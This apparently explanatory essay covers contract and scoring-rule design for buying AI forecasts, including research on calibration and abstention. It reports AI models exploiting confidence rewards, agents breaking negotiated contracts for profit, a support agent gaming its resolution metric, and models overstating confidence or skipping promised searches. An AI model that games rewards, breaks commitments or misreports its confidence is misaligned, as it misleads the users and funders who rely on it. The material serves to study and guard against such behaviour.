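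The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It sends every short answer to the second check and pays $0.47 if the answer wins. This makes GPT-4o the supplier's most profitable choice and leaves the user with $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than the best contract that doesn't adapt.

Inspecting the short answers costs less because only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short. It costs an average of 3.3 cents a question, while inspecting the long ones would cost about 27 cents. Comparing long answers would reveal more about the model, since GPT-4o wins 55% of those comparisons and GPT-4o Mini wins 44%. For short answers, GPT-4o wins 46% and GPT-4o Mini wins 39%.

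The advantage remained when the inspection cost was five times higher or lower. The adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of random redraws of the question set, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%. It cannot do worse under the estimated probabilities, because a user who prefers to check everything or nothing can still write that into the contract.

In the coding experiment, the supplier chooses among six models, and the user runs two tests and may then run eight more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra tests if both initial tests pass. As tests get more expensive, it becomes better to run the extra ones only if both initial tests fail, and eventually not to run them at all. With GPT-5, both initial tests pass about 42% of the time and both fail about 12% of the time, so running the extra tests only after two failures requires far fewer tests. For the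 costs in this experiment, the best design had 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the model and describes the second check as a second opinion. For example, a user can see for free whether a program compiles and can pay a programmer to read it. The paper also shows how the cost of checking can use up the whole benefit. Suppose the good model costs the supplier $1 to run and produces $2 of value, the bad one costs nothing and produces nothing, and the free check reveals nothing. If a second opinion costs $1, the user must spend $1 on checking and $1 on the supplier to get $2 of value. The user therefore gains nothing, even though the work is worth $1 more than it costs the supplier to produce.

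A user can save money by checking answers at random and paying more when a checked answer passes. It could inspect one answer in ten and pay ten times as much for a pass, or one in a hundred and pay a hundred times as much. The supplier's average payment stays the same while the inspection cost approaches zero, so there is no best contract, because checking less often and paying more for a pass always lowers the total cost. *Adaptive Contracts* considers two realistic restrictions that prevent this. Either the user can't commit to a probability of checking, or a check can only reduce the payment. In one example under these rules, random checks lowered the user's total cost from 6.6 to between 6.3 and 6.4, a saving of 3 to 4%.

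A funder could use software to check whether each forecast draws on the trial's registered design and the drug's earlier results, then pay a specialist to rework a selected few. This would give a capable supplier a reason to use its better system, but it would not screen out a supplier that has nothing better. In the experiment with 805 questions, a company that had only GPT-3.5 Turbo would collect about 4.5 cents an answer and spend 0.03 cents producing it, so it would gladly sign the contract.

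### Terms that a supplier has offered

Foster and Young suggested in *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007) that fund managers could guarantee a limit on losses, much as car makers offer warranties. Some AI suppliers now offer something similar. The software company Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and charges for outcomes such as resolved conversations. Its *Fin Guarantee* (2025) adds a refund for new customers, and its *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* promised large customers $1 million if Fin resolved too few conversations.

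| Terms | What triggers the payment | Who judges | What is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per resolution | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | The supplier's system, from the customer's behavior | The buyer can set a hard limit on use |
| Refund | The buyer asks within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations | The buyer, who needs no reason | The refund covers only spending on Fin, up to $1 million |
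| Performance guarantee | The resolution rate stays below 65% | Whoever counts the resolutions | The payment is $1 million |

An incompetent supplier would accept the first kind of terms because it never has to pay. It can also be paid for useless answers because of how a resolution is defined. Fin's billing rules exclude conversations that it passes to a human under the buyer's escalation rules, and those in which the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question. But a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer believes a wrong answer and leaves, or gives up in frustration. If 30% of customers who got useless answers left quietly, the supplier would be paid for 30% of those answers.

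Fin also charges for sorting sales prospects, at $9.99 for each one that meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one that doesn't. A supplier paid this way earns about ten times as much for a "yes", whether or not the prospect buys. A drug funder that paid more for recommendations than for rejections would give its advisor the same incentive to say yes.

Under the refund, the supplier risks only working for nothing. Suppose running the system costs 20% of the price. An incompetent supplier then loses money only if more than 80% of its buyers ask for a refund. Buyers who don't measure the quality of the answers have no reason to ask for one. The refund works best when the buyer can recognize bad advice within 90 days, but a funder waiting three years for a trial result can't do that.

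The 65% guarantee is the closest of the three to a bond, since the supplier promises a fixed $1 million regardless of what the buyer has paid. Fin limited it to buyers with more than 250,000 conversations a month. At about $1 per resolution, a system that resolved 30% of 250,000 conversations would bring in $75,000 a month and need more than 13 months to earn back the $1 million. So a supplier that expected to miss the target would lose money if results were measured over a period much shorter than a year, even before running costs. Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%, up from 30% at launch, so it would comfortably exceed the target with a typical buyer.

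Two features weaken the guarantee as evidence of competence. If it counts resolutions the same way as the bill, a system can reach 65% partly by discouraging people from asking again. A buyer could address this by reviewing a random sample of conversations in which the customer simply left. Buyers also had to apply, so the supplier could favor those whose questions are easy. If it did, the guarantee is weak evidence of how the system would perform for other buyers.

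A forecasting supplier could offer the funder a cleaner version by promising to pay $1 million if its average Brier score over the next 100 trials is below −0.45. Always answering 0.5 would score −0.50. The published results would determine whether the supplier owed the money, so neither side would have to judge the quality of the advice. The funder would still have to choose the trials, so that the supplier couldn't pick the easy ones.

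### What insurance does to a bond

A small supplier may have a good system but no money for a bond. An insurer could post the bond for a premium and pay the funder, up to the policy limit, if the system fails the agreed test. The funder could then collect the penalty, but the penalty may no longer affect the supplier.

With the same $42,900 bond and $100,000 prize, an uninformed supplier forfeits the bond 70% of the time, so fair insurance against forfeiture would cost it $30,030. That is slightly more than the $30,000 it expects from the prize, so it stays out. The fair premium for a supplier that passes 80% of the time is only $8,580. If the insurer can tell the two apart, the contract screens out uninformed suppliers as well as it did without insurance.

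If the insurer can't tell informed suppliers from uninformed ones, and half its clients are of each kind, it has to charge everyone about $19,300. At that price, an uninformed supplier expects to gain $10,700, so it signs. Making suppliers bear part of the loss hardly helps when the bond is this close to the minimum, because an uninformed supplier would still sign unless it bore almost all of the loss. An informed supplier that has the cash would rather post its own bond, which costs it $8,580 on average, than pay $19,300. That leaves the insurer with a larger share of uninformed suppliers, so it has to raise its price.

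Insurance also weakens the supplier's incentive to use a better model. Suppose a cheaper model would lower the chance of passing from 80% to 70%. A supplier that has posted its own bond would lose $14,290 on average by switching, since it risks both the prize and the bond. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would lose only $10,000.

The funder should therefore ask how the insurer sets its premiums. An insurer that tests each system on fresh cases can charge incompetent suppliers enough to keep them away. One that relies on past claims can be fooled in the same way as Oz's investors. The advisor that never predicts a safety problem has a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without a claim, which would qualify it for the lowest premium.

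## Getting an AI model to decline when it does not know

Bonds and entry fees affect the company that supplies an AI system. The model that writes the forecast has no money to lose, but its developers can reward or penalize each kind of answer during training, and a user can state a scoring rule in the instructions. These rewards or scores then serve as the contract, and abstention (declining to answer) corresponds to refusing to sign it.

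### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently in part because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade answers this way.

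Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which answering pays better than abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75 it is 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering when the instructions told it to abstain.

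Suppose the funder asks a model whether each of 100 trials will succeed. The model has useful evidence on 40 of them and gets 90% of those right. It can only guess on the other 60, and it gets half of those right.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Total if it answers all 100 | Total if it abstains on the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 66 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
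| 0.75 | 3 | −36 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −240 | 0 |

The threshold has to be higher than the accuracy a model can reach without knowing anything. Always answering "no" to the earlier question about serious safety problems is right 99% of the time, so the penalty for a wrong answer to that question must exceed 99 points. A high threshold also loses some real knowledge, as the screening contracts did. For example, at a threshold of 0.75, a model that correctly puts a trial's chance of success at 0.6 will abstain.

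Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the confidence threshold for answering, which depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A single model can then adapt to whatever penalty applies. When the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because one that declines often does better under harsh grading and one that rarely declines does better under lenient grading.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

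A developer can train a model on a single fixed penalty, but the model then learns a single threshold. To serve users with different thresholds, the developer can train the model to state its confidence and let each user decide which answers to accept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method of this kind called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

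y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier penalty. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence loses 1.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to report q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. The formula simplifies to 2qy − q², twice the payment in the simplest contract that gave an expert a share in the result of the option it recommended. Here the model in effect recommends an answer and predicts whether it is right.

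Multiplying Kalai and colleagues' points for a confidence threshold t by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that RLCR's reward is twice this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training on RLCR's reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold.

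The balance between the correctness reward and the confidence penalty matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns against replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. A bounded penalty can create the same problem if it is too large. If the developer doubled the Brier penalty, the average score for honest confidence would be p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any answer with less than an even chance of being right, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on practical datasets exploited some rewards that combine correctness and confidence.

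### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Some researchers trained a model with randomly drawn thresholds and Kalai and colleagues' points as the reward, but it behaved the same at every threshold. Later, He and colleagues trained a model to take the threshold from the user's prompt and decide for itself whether to answer.

He and colleagues trace the failure to a step in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO generates several responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses to a question abstain, earning 0, and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer earns −1, which is 0.5 below the group's average. At 0.9, it earns −9, which is 4.5 below. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so after the division a wrong answer counts as −1 in both cases, and raising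 the threshold doesn't change what the model learns from the group. This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards, and groups that included correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions were rare.

They removed the division, but very large penalties could then dominate the training. To prevent this, they also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly later. Multiplying all three rewards by the same number does not change the confidence threshold.

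They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. The smaller model learned to adjust to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the target.

The next table compares three kinds of training on eight benchmarks combined. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of the answers fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds and counted as zero wherever the model met the threshold. For the models trained on Brier rewards, the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the stated confidence.

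| Model and reward | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, right or wrong | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B, Brier | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, stated thresholds | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, right or wrong | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B, Brier | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, stated thresholds | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

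Both alternatives scored better than right-or-wrong rewards, with little loss of accuracy. Training on stated thresholds worked better than the other alternative for the larger model. For the smaller model, it kept accuracy closer to the target but scored lower.

The larger model failed on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, though the pooled figures do not show this. Its average shortfall there was 37 points, which is what one would expect if about 9% of the answers it gave were right at every threshold. When it had to answer every question, it got 8.3% right. It lost fewer points than the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so it must have abstained more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than the ones it withheld.

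In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had less success with another open model, OLMo 3 7B. After training on some thresholds, the model did not follow others consistently, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often did not match the rule it was trained on.

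### Offering a model paid work

Most buyers cannot retrain the model they use, so they can only write the terms into its instructions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models programming jobs. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the confidence threshold for accepting a job was 0.5. Each model received 512 sequences of nine offers. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the job and learned the result before the next offer.

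Half the jobs came from a set that every tested model could solve and half from a set that none could, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model that accepted every job would therefore break even on average, and one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would earn $4.50 a sequence.

The tested models were Llama models, GPT models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5, all with hidden reasoning switched off. All of them overestimated their chances of success, even after failing repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cautious and by the fifth offer accepted about half the jobs, which raised its profit, although it got no better at telling easy jobs from hard ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and roughly broke even.

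The models' choices were nonetheless consistent with their own estimates of their chance of success. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues found the cutoff in these estimates that best separated the jobs a model accepted from those it declined, and the cutoffs accounted for nearly all the decisions. They also implied that every model was risk-averse, accepting a bet of $1 to win $1 only at better than even odds.

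Such caution can partly make up for overconfidence. A model that overstates its chances by 20 percentage points, but requires an estimated 70% chance of winning before it accepts an even bet, makes the same choices as a model with accurate estimates and no dislike of risk. However, the two errors cancel only by luck, and a different penalty could mean that they no longer do.

Doing the work doesn't reliably improve a model's estimate of its chances of success. In a further experiment on longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at judging their chances than those that did not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found that AI agents were less well calibrated after a task than before it. A funder should therefore ask how confident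 the advisor is both before and after it writes its analysis, and check which figure predicts better.

### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer, which Barkan and colleagues had kept at $1. Their test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducts between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 99% when the penalty is 100.

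They tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Their stated confidence also changed little, so they had not become surer of their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, an answer given with that confidence has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points. Only 26% of the model's decisions at these penalties matched its stated confidence. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

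Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, keeping an answer if its stated confidence was above the threshold and counting it as an abstention otherwise. This improved the results of all ten models on the exam. The table shows six of the models at penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties do not dominate the comparison.

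| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

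All ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. Applying the threshold from outside helps when a model answers despite low confidence, but it cannot catch a wrong answer given with 99% confidence.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Barkan and colleagues tested whether some cutoff described a model's choices at a single penalty, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the cutoff moved to the right place as the penalty changed. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. For example, a model that always declined below 70% confidence would look consistent in the job experiment, where the researchers fitted the cutoff to its choices. But under a penalty of 10 it should decline below 91%, so any answer it gave with 70% to 91% confidence would count against it.

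The results agree where the experiments overlap. Up to a penalty of 5, the models' decisions in RiskEval mostly matched their stated confidence. This is weak evidence because a model that claims 90% confidence and answers everything also looks consistent at low penalties. The job experiment is more informative here because the models turned down some offers, and their estimates predicted which ones.

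The experiments also presented the choice differently. Barkan and colleagues' models decided before doing the work, right after estimating their chances of success, and could see their earlier failures. The instructions warned them about overconfidence and told them to decline jobs they doubted they could do. In RiskEval, the models answered and stated their confidence in the same response, and received no feedback. To test which differences matter, a researcher could repeat the job experiment with penalties of $1, $10 and $100, once with the warnings and feedback and once without.

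Other work supports the view that models act on confidence but adjust poorly to stated terms. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence directly to Gemma's internal activity made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding applies to models that already use the option.

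When Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be to answer, the models abstained more as that threshold rose, but their abstentions did not match the rule. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model following the rule would never have abstained.

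Moon tested whether models can apply a threshold when they don't have to judge their own knowledge. He gave each model a threshold and the probability that a proposed answer was right, then asked it to give the answer or abstain. At a probability of 80%, for example, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. Twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

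Larger models seem to do better. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models chose better when the decision was posed on its own, or when they answered, estimated their confidence, and then worked out the expected value. He cites a 2026 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had never answered.

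### How the offer to abstain is worded

The wording of the offer can matter more than the numbers in it. Moon used a version of the rule in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns the threshold, t. Subtracting t from each payment and dividing by 1 − t gives the original points, so the incentives are the same. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

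A funder that saw the 91% could ask the same questions at several thresholds to check whether the model was really responding to the penalty. If the model declines a question at 0.5, it should also decline it at 0.9. In Moon's tests without the extra line, one model broke this rule on up to 40% of questions.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that models respond more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for being wrong. They offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.7. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess to see what it had withheld.

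| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Confidence threshold | Wrong answers it withheld | Right answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering at all, since a right answer could earn at most 1. The model seems to have reacted to the emphasis on abstaining without working out what each choice was worth. Moon suggests that his results and these are consistent if having a reward for abstaining matters more than its size.

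Asking for a confidence figure made GPT-5 mini's abstentions more selective. With a prompt that combined the payoffs with general advice about honesty, the model answered 56% of the questions when Zong and colleagues asked for its confidence and only 25% when they did not. Without that request, it withheld many more answers that would have been right. A bare instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain led Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

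Part of the problem may lie in how models turn internal signals into a decision. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. They measured the margin between each model's strongest tendency to answer and its strongest tendency to abstain, just before it began to write. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin favored answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small program that read the relevant internal signals decided correctly 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did. A supplier with access to the model's internals could use such a program, but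 a funder that only sees the answers could not.

### Planting questions that have no answer

A buyer can also test how a finished product behaves when it lacks the information to answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from documents the customer uploads. They asked 1,000 factual questions three times each. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of these questions, so the correct response to those was to decline.

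| Product | Underlying model | Right when it answered | Answered without support in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 22% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 98% |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 17% |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Many of the unsupported answers were right, including 33 of Gemini's 53, because the models had learned the facts in training. They would not have learned the facts about a new drug this way.

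The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the instructions did not favor its product. The OpenAI and Gemini products were told to decline when the documents lacked an answer, and CustomGPT.ai's was not. None of the products was told that 4 points would be deducted for a wrong answer, so the test measures their ordinary behavior and not their response to a penalty. The funder could run a similar test by removing a drug's early results from the files it gives the advisor and then asking about those results.

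### Keeping a contract after accepting it

An AI agent that accepts terms may later break them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks of payments and deliveries. The simulation did not force the agents to comply. They broke the contract in 16% to 90% of runs, often for extra profit when they could easily have complied.

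When the researchers instructed the agents not to defect or described institutional incentives against it, the defection rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the agents also earned much less. So written terms can greatly change behavior, at least when they concern what the agent does rather than what it knows. An agent can decide to deliver the goods, but to avoid wrong forecasts it must be able to tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

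A model may agree to search the trial registry before answering and then not search it, so the funder should check the search log.

### When the advisor misjudges its own chances

The screening theorems assume that an advisor correctly works out what a contract is worth given its beliefs, and in the useful cases those beliefs must also bear some relation to the truth. The experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. Models often fail to adjust to the stated stakes, and when they do act on their estimates, these are usually too high.

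Overconfidence can even make a screening contract exclude the better advisor and keep the worse one. Suppose one model is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time but reports 95%. At a threshold of 0.75, both answer. The first earns an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 points per question. The second would earn 0.8 if its reported confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.6. If the funder raises the threshold to 0.9 to exclude the second model, the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 9 points, and the first model abstains while the second keeps answering. Only a threshold above 0.95 would deter the overconfident model, but the accurate one abstains at any threshold above 0.85.

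The funder can do better by measuring how often each model's forecasts come true at each level of confidence. If forecasts that a model gave with 95% confidence have come true 60% of the time, the funder can read 95% as 60% and apply its own threshold to the corrected figure. The model then doesn't have to account for the penalty. The corrected figures still need to differ between questions the model can answer and those it can't. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested could distinguish the two better than chance, but if a model gives 95% for every trial, the funder can't use its confidence to decide which forecasts to rely on.

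The correction may not carry over to other kinds of question. Moon asked models separately for the probability that their answers were right, corrected those figures using known results, and applied the threshold outside the model. With corrections based on the same questions, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when he based the corrections on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method did worse than the plain instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A funder would need a record of forecasts made before the results were public, for trials like the ones it plans to ask about. It should also repeat the measurement for every new model, since stronger models have already replaced most of those in these experiments.

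Once a supplier knows which confidence figures lead to payment, it has a reason to train its model to report higher ones. The funder can remove that reason by charging the supplier for wrong answers, provided the supplier knows how often its model is right and can pay the penalty. Otherwise, the funder has to limit which decisions can be based on the advice.

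## Limiting the harm when the uninformed cannot be kept out

A funder that cannot keep uninformed advisors out can still try to stop them from making its decisions worse. It can set their pay so that repeating the funder's own view is their safest choice, and it can limit how many decisions advice can change. Neither measure requires the funder to know which advisors are informed.

### Paying only for improvement on the prior

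The contract in Sandroni's *At Least Do No Harm* pays the advisor its score minus the score that the principal's prior would have earned. Suppose the funder's prior gives a trial a 0.3 chance of success. Under the Brier score, an advisor that reports a probability p of success then receives 0.98 − 2(1 − p)² points after a success and 0.18 − 2p² after a failure.

| Report | Payment if the trial succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average if the true chance is 0.3 | Average if it is 0.8 |
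|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.32 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | −1.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

This is the payment for rival advisors, with the funder's prior in place of the rival's forecast and no bonus. If the true chance is t, the advisor therefore expects

2(t − 0.3)² − 2(t − p)².

An informed advisor again does best by reporting the truth. An advisor that knows the chance is 0.8 expects 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 points, or $5,000 at $10,000 a point. No informed advisor expects to lose money, so they all accept the contract.

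An uninformed advisor that judges by the worst case must consider the case where the funder's prior is correct. If the true chance is 0.3, the first term is zero, and any report other than 0.3 loses 2(p − 0.3)² on average. Choosing the report at random doesn't help, because the average squared error is positive unless every draw is 0.3. Reporting 0.3 pays zero whatever happens, so no other strategy guarantees as much. The advisor therefore repeats the prior, earns nothing and leaves the funder's decision unchanged. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Sandroni's proof covers any finite number of outcomes and any proper scoring rule.

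With a prior of 0.5, this contract is the Brier score plus a fee of 0.5, the smallest fee that attracts every informed advisor. The impossibility theorem implies that uninformed advisors will accept such a contract too, but Sandroni sets the terms so that their acceptance does no damage.

Sandroni also shows that the funder doesn't need to know how the advisor feels about risk. A standard approach is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. For example, the advisor could start with a 50% chance of winning $40,000, which changes by 25 percentage points for each Brier point. Any advisor that prefers winning to losing then does best by maximizing its average score, however much it dislikes risk. An advisor that knows the event has a 0.8 chance of happening wins 62.5% of the time. The advisor never has to pay anything, but the funder now gives $20,000 on average to one that only repeats the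 prior.

### Where the protection fails

Because the contract needs a trial result, it protects the funder better against uninformed advice to run a trial than against uninformed advice to skip one. Suppose the funder runs a trial only if the reported chance is at least 0.5, and pays nothing if the trial doesn't run. With a prior of 0.3, the funder would have rejected the drug anyway, and a cautious uninformed advisor has no reason to talk the funder into a trial. With a prior of 0.6, the funder would have run the trial, but an uninformed advisor can stop it by reporting 0.1. The advisor then earns zero, the same as it would earn by repeating the prior. To prevent this, the funder would again have to run some rejected trials at random.

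Even an informed advisor may mislead the funder slightly. With a prior of 0.3, an advisor that knows the chance is 0.45 earns nothing by reporting that figure, because the trial won't run. If it reports 0.5 instead, it expects to earn 0.04 points, or $400.

Sandroni's result depends on the worst-case assumption, whereas the impossibility theorem also holds for less cautious advisors. In his Jotwell review, the law professor Joshua Teitelbaum calls this perhaps the strongest assumption in the paper, but he tends to agree with the economist Kevin Bryan that it makes sense for a charlatan who knows nothing about the true odds.

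An advisor that thinks it knows something behaves differently. Suppose it judges by the worst case but is sure that the chance lies between 0.5 and 0.9. It does best to report 0.5, the end of its range nearest the prior, and it believes this report will earn it at least 0.08 points on average. If its range is wrong, it misleads the funder, though its report stays as close to the prior as its beliefs allow.

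An overconfident advisor has no such restraint. If it believes for no good reason that the chance of success is 0.8, it reports 0.8 and expects to earn $5,000. Suppose the true chance is 0.3, the trial costs $500,000, and success is worth $1 million. A funder that acts on the report loses $200,000 on average and recovers only $5,000 of that from the advisor.

The funder could raise the stakes until the advisor's average loss covered the funder's, but that would take $400,000 a point. An informed advisor that knew the chance of success was 0.8 would then expect to receive $200,000 of the trial's $300,000 average value, and would owe $440,000 if the trial failed. A do-no-harm payment is weak protection if the model's own confidence determines the report, because the AI models in the experiments on abstention usually overestimated their chances. It works better if the company decides what to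 report and knows that its system has no useful record.

### Harmless theories over a long record

Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, apply the same idea to an advisor that offers a theory of how events will unfold. Their test always passes a true theory. It passes a false one only if adopting it in place of the principal's initial theory would do no substantial harm.

For example, suppose the funder initially believes that every trial has a 1/2 chance of success, and the advisor's theory puts every chance at 3/4. If the funder is right, the success rate will settle at 1/2. Under the advisor's theory, that result has probability zero, so the test can reject the theory without any risk of rejecting a true one.

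Suppose the advisor's theory differs from the funder's only for the first 100 trials. Any record possible under one theory is also possible under the other, so the advisor passes even if its theory is false. But the funder can go wrong by relying on the theory only 100 times, which hardly matters if it cares about the average over an endless series.

The test gives a result only after the entire infinite series, so the funder cannot use it to decide whom to follow in the meantime. Echenique and Shmaya also measure harm using the predictions of the principal's initial theory. Their guarantee therefore doesn't limit the funder's actual losses if both theories in the first example are wrong, as they would be if the true chance were 0.3.

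In a society of cautious principals who start from different theories, some versions of the test lead the society to reject most theories, including true ones. Other versions lead it to accept true theories and reject false ones.

### Dismissing an advisor whose advice does not pay

Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* (2011), replace the goal of identifying the advisor's type with two others. If the advisor is informed, the principal should do almost as well as if the advisor shared everything it knew and charged only for its time. If the advisor is uninformed, the principal should end up almost no worse off than without an advisor. The second goal has to hold for every possible series of outcomes, not just on average.

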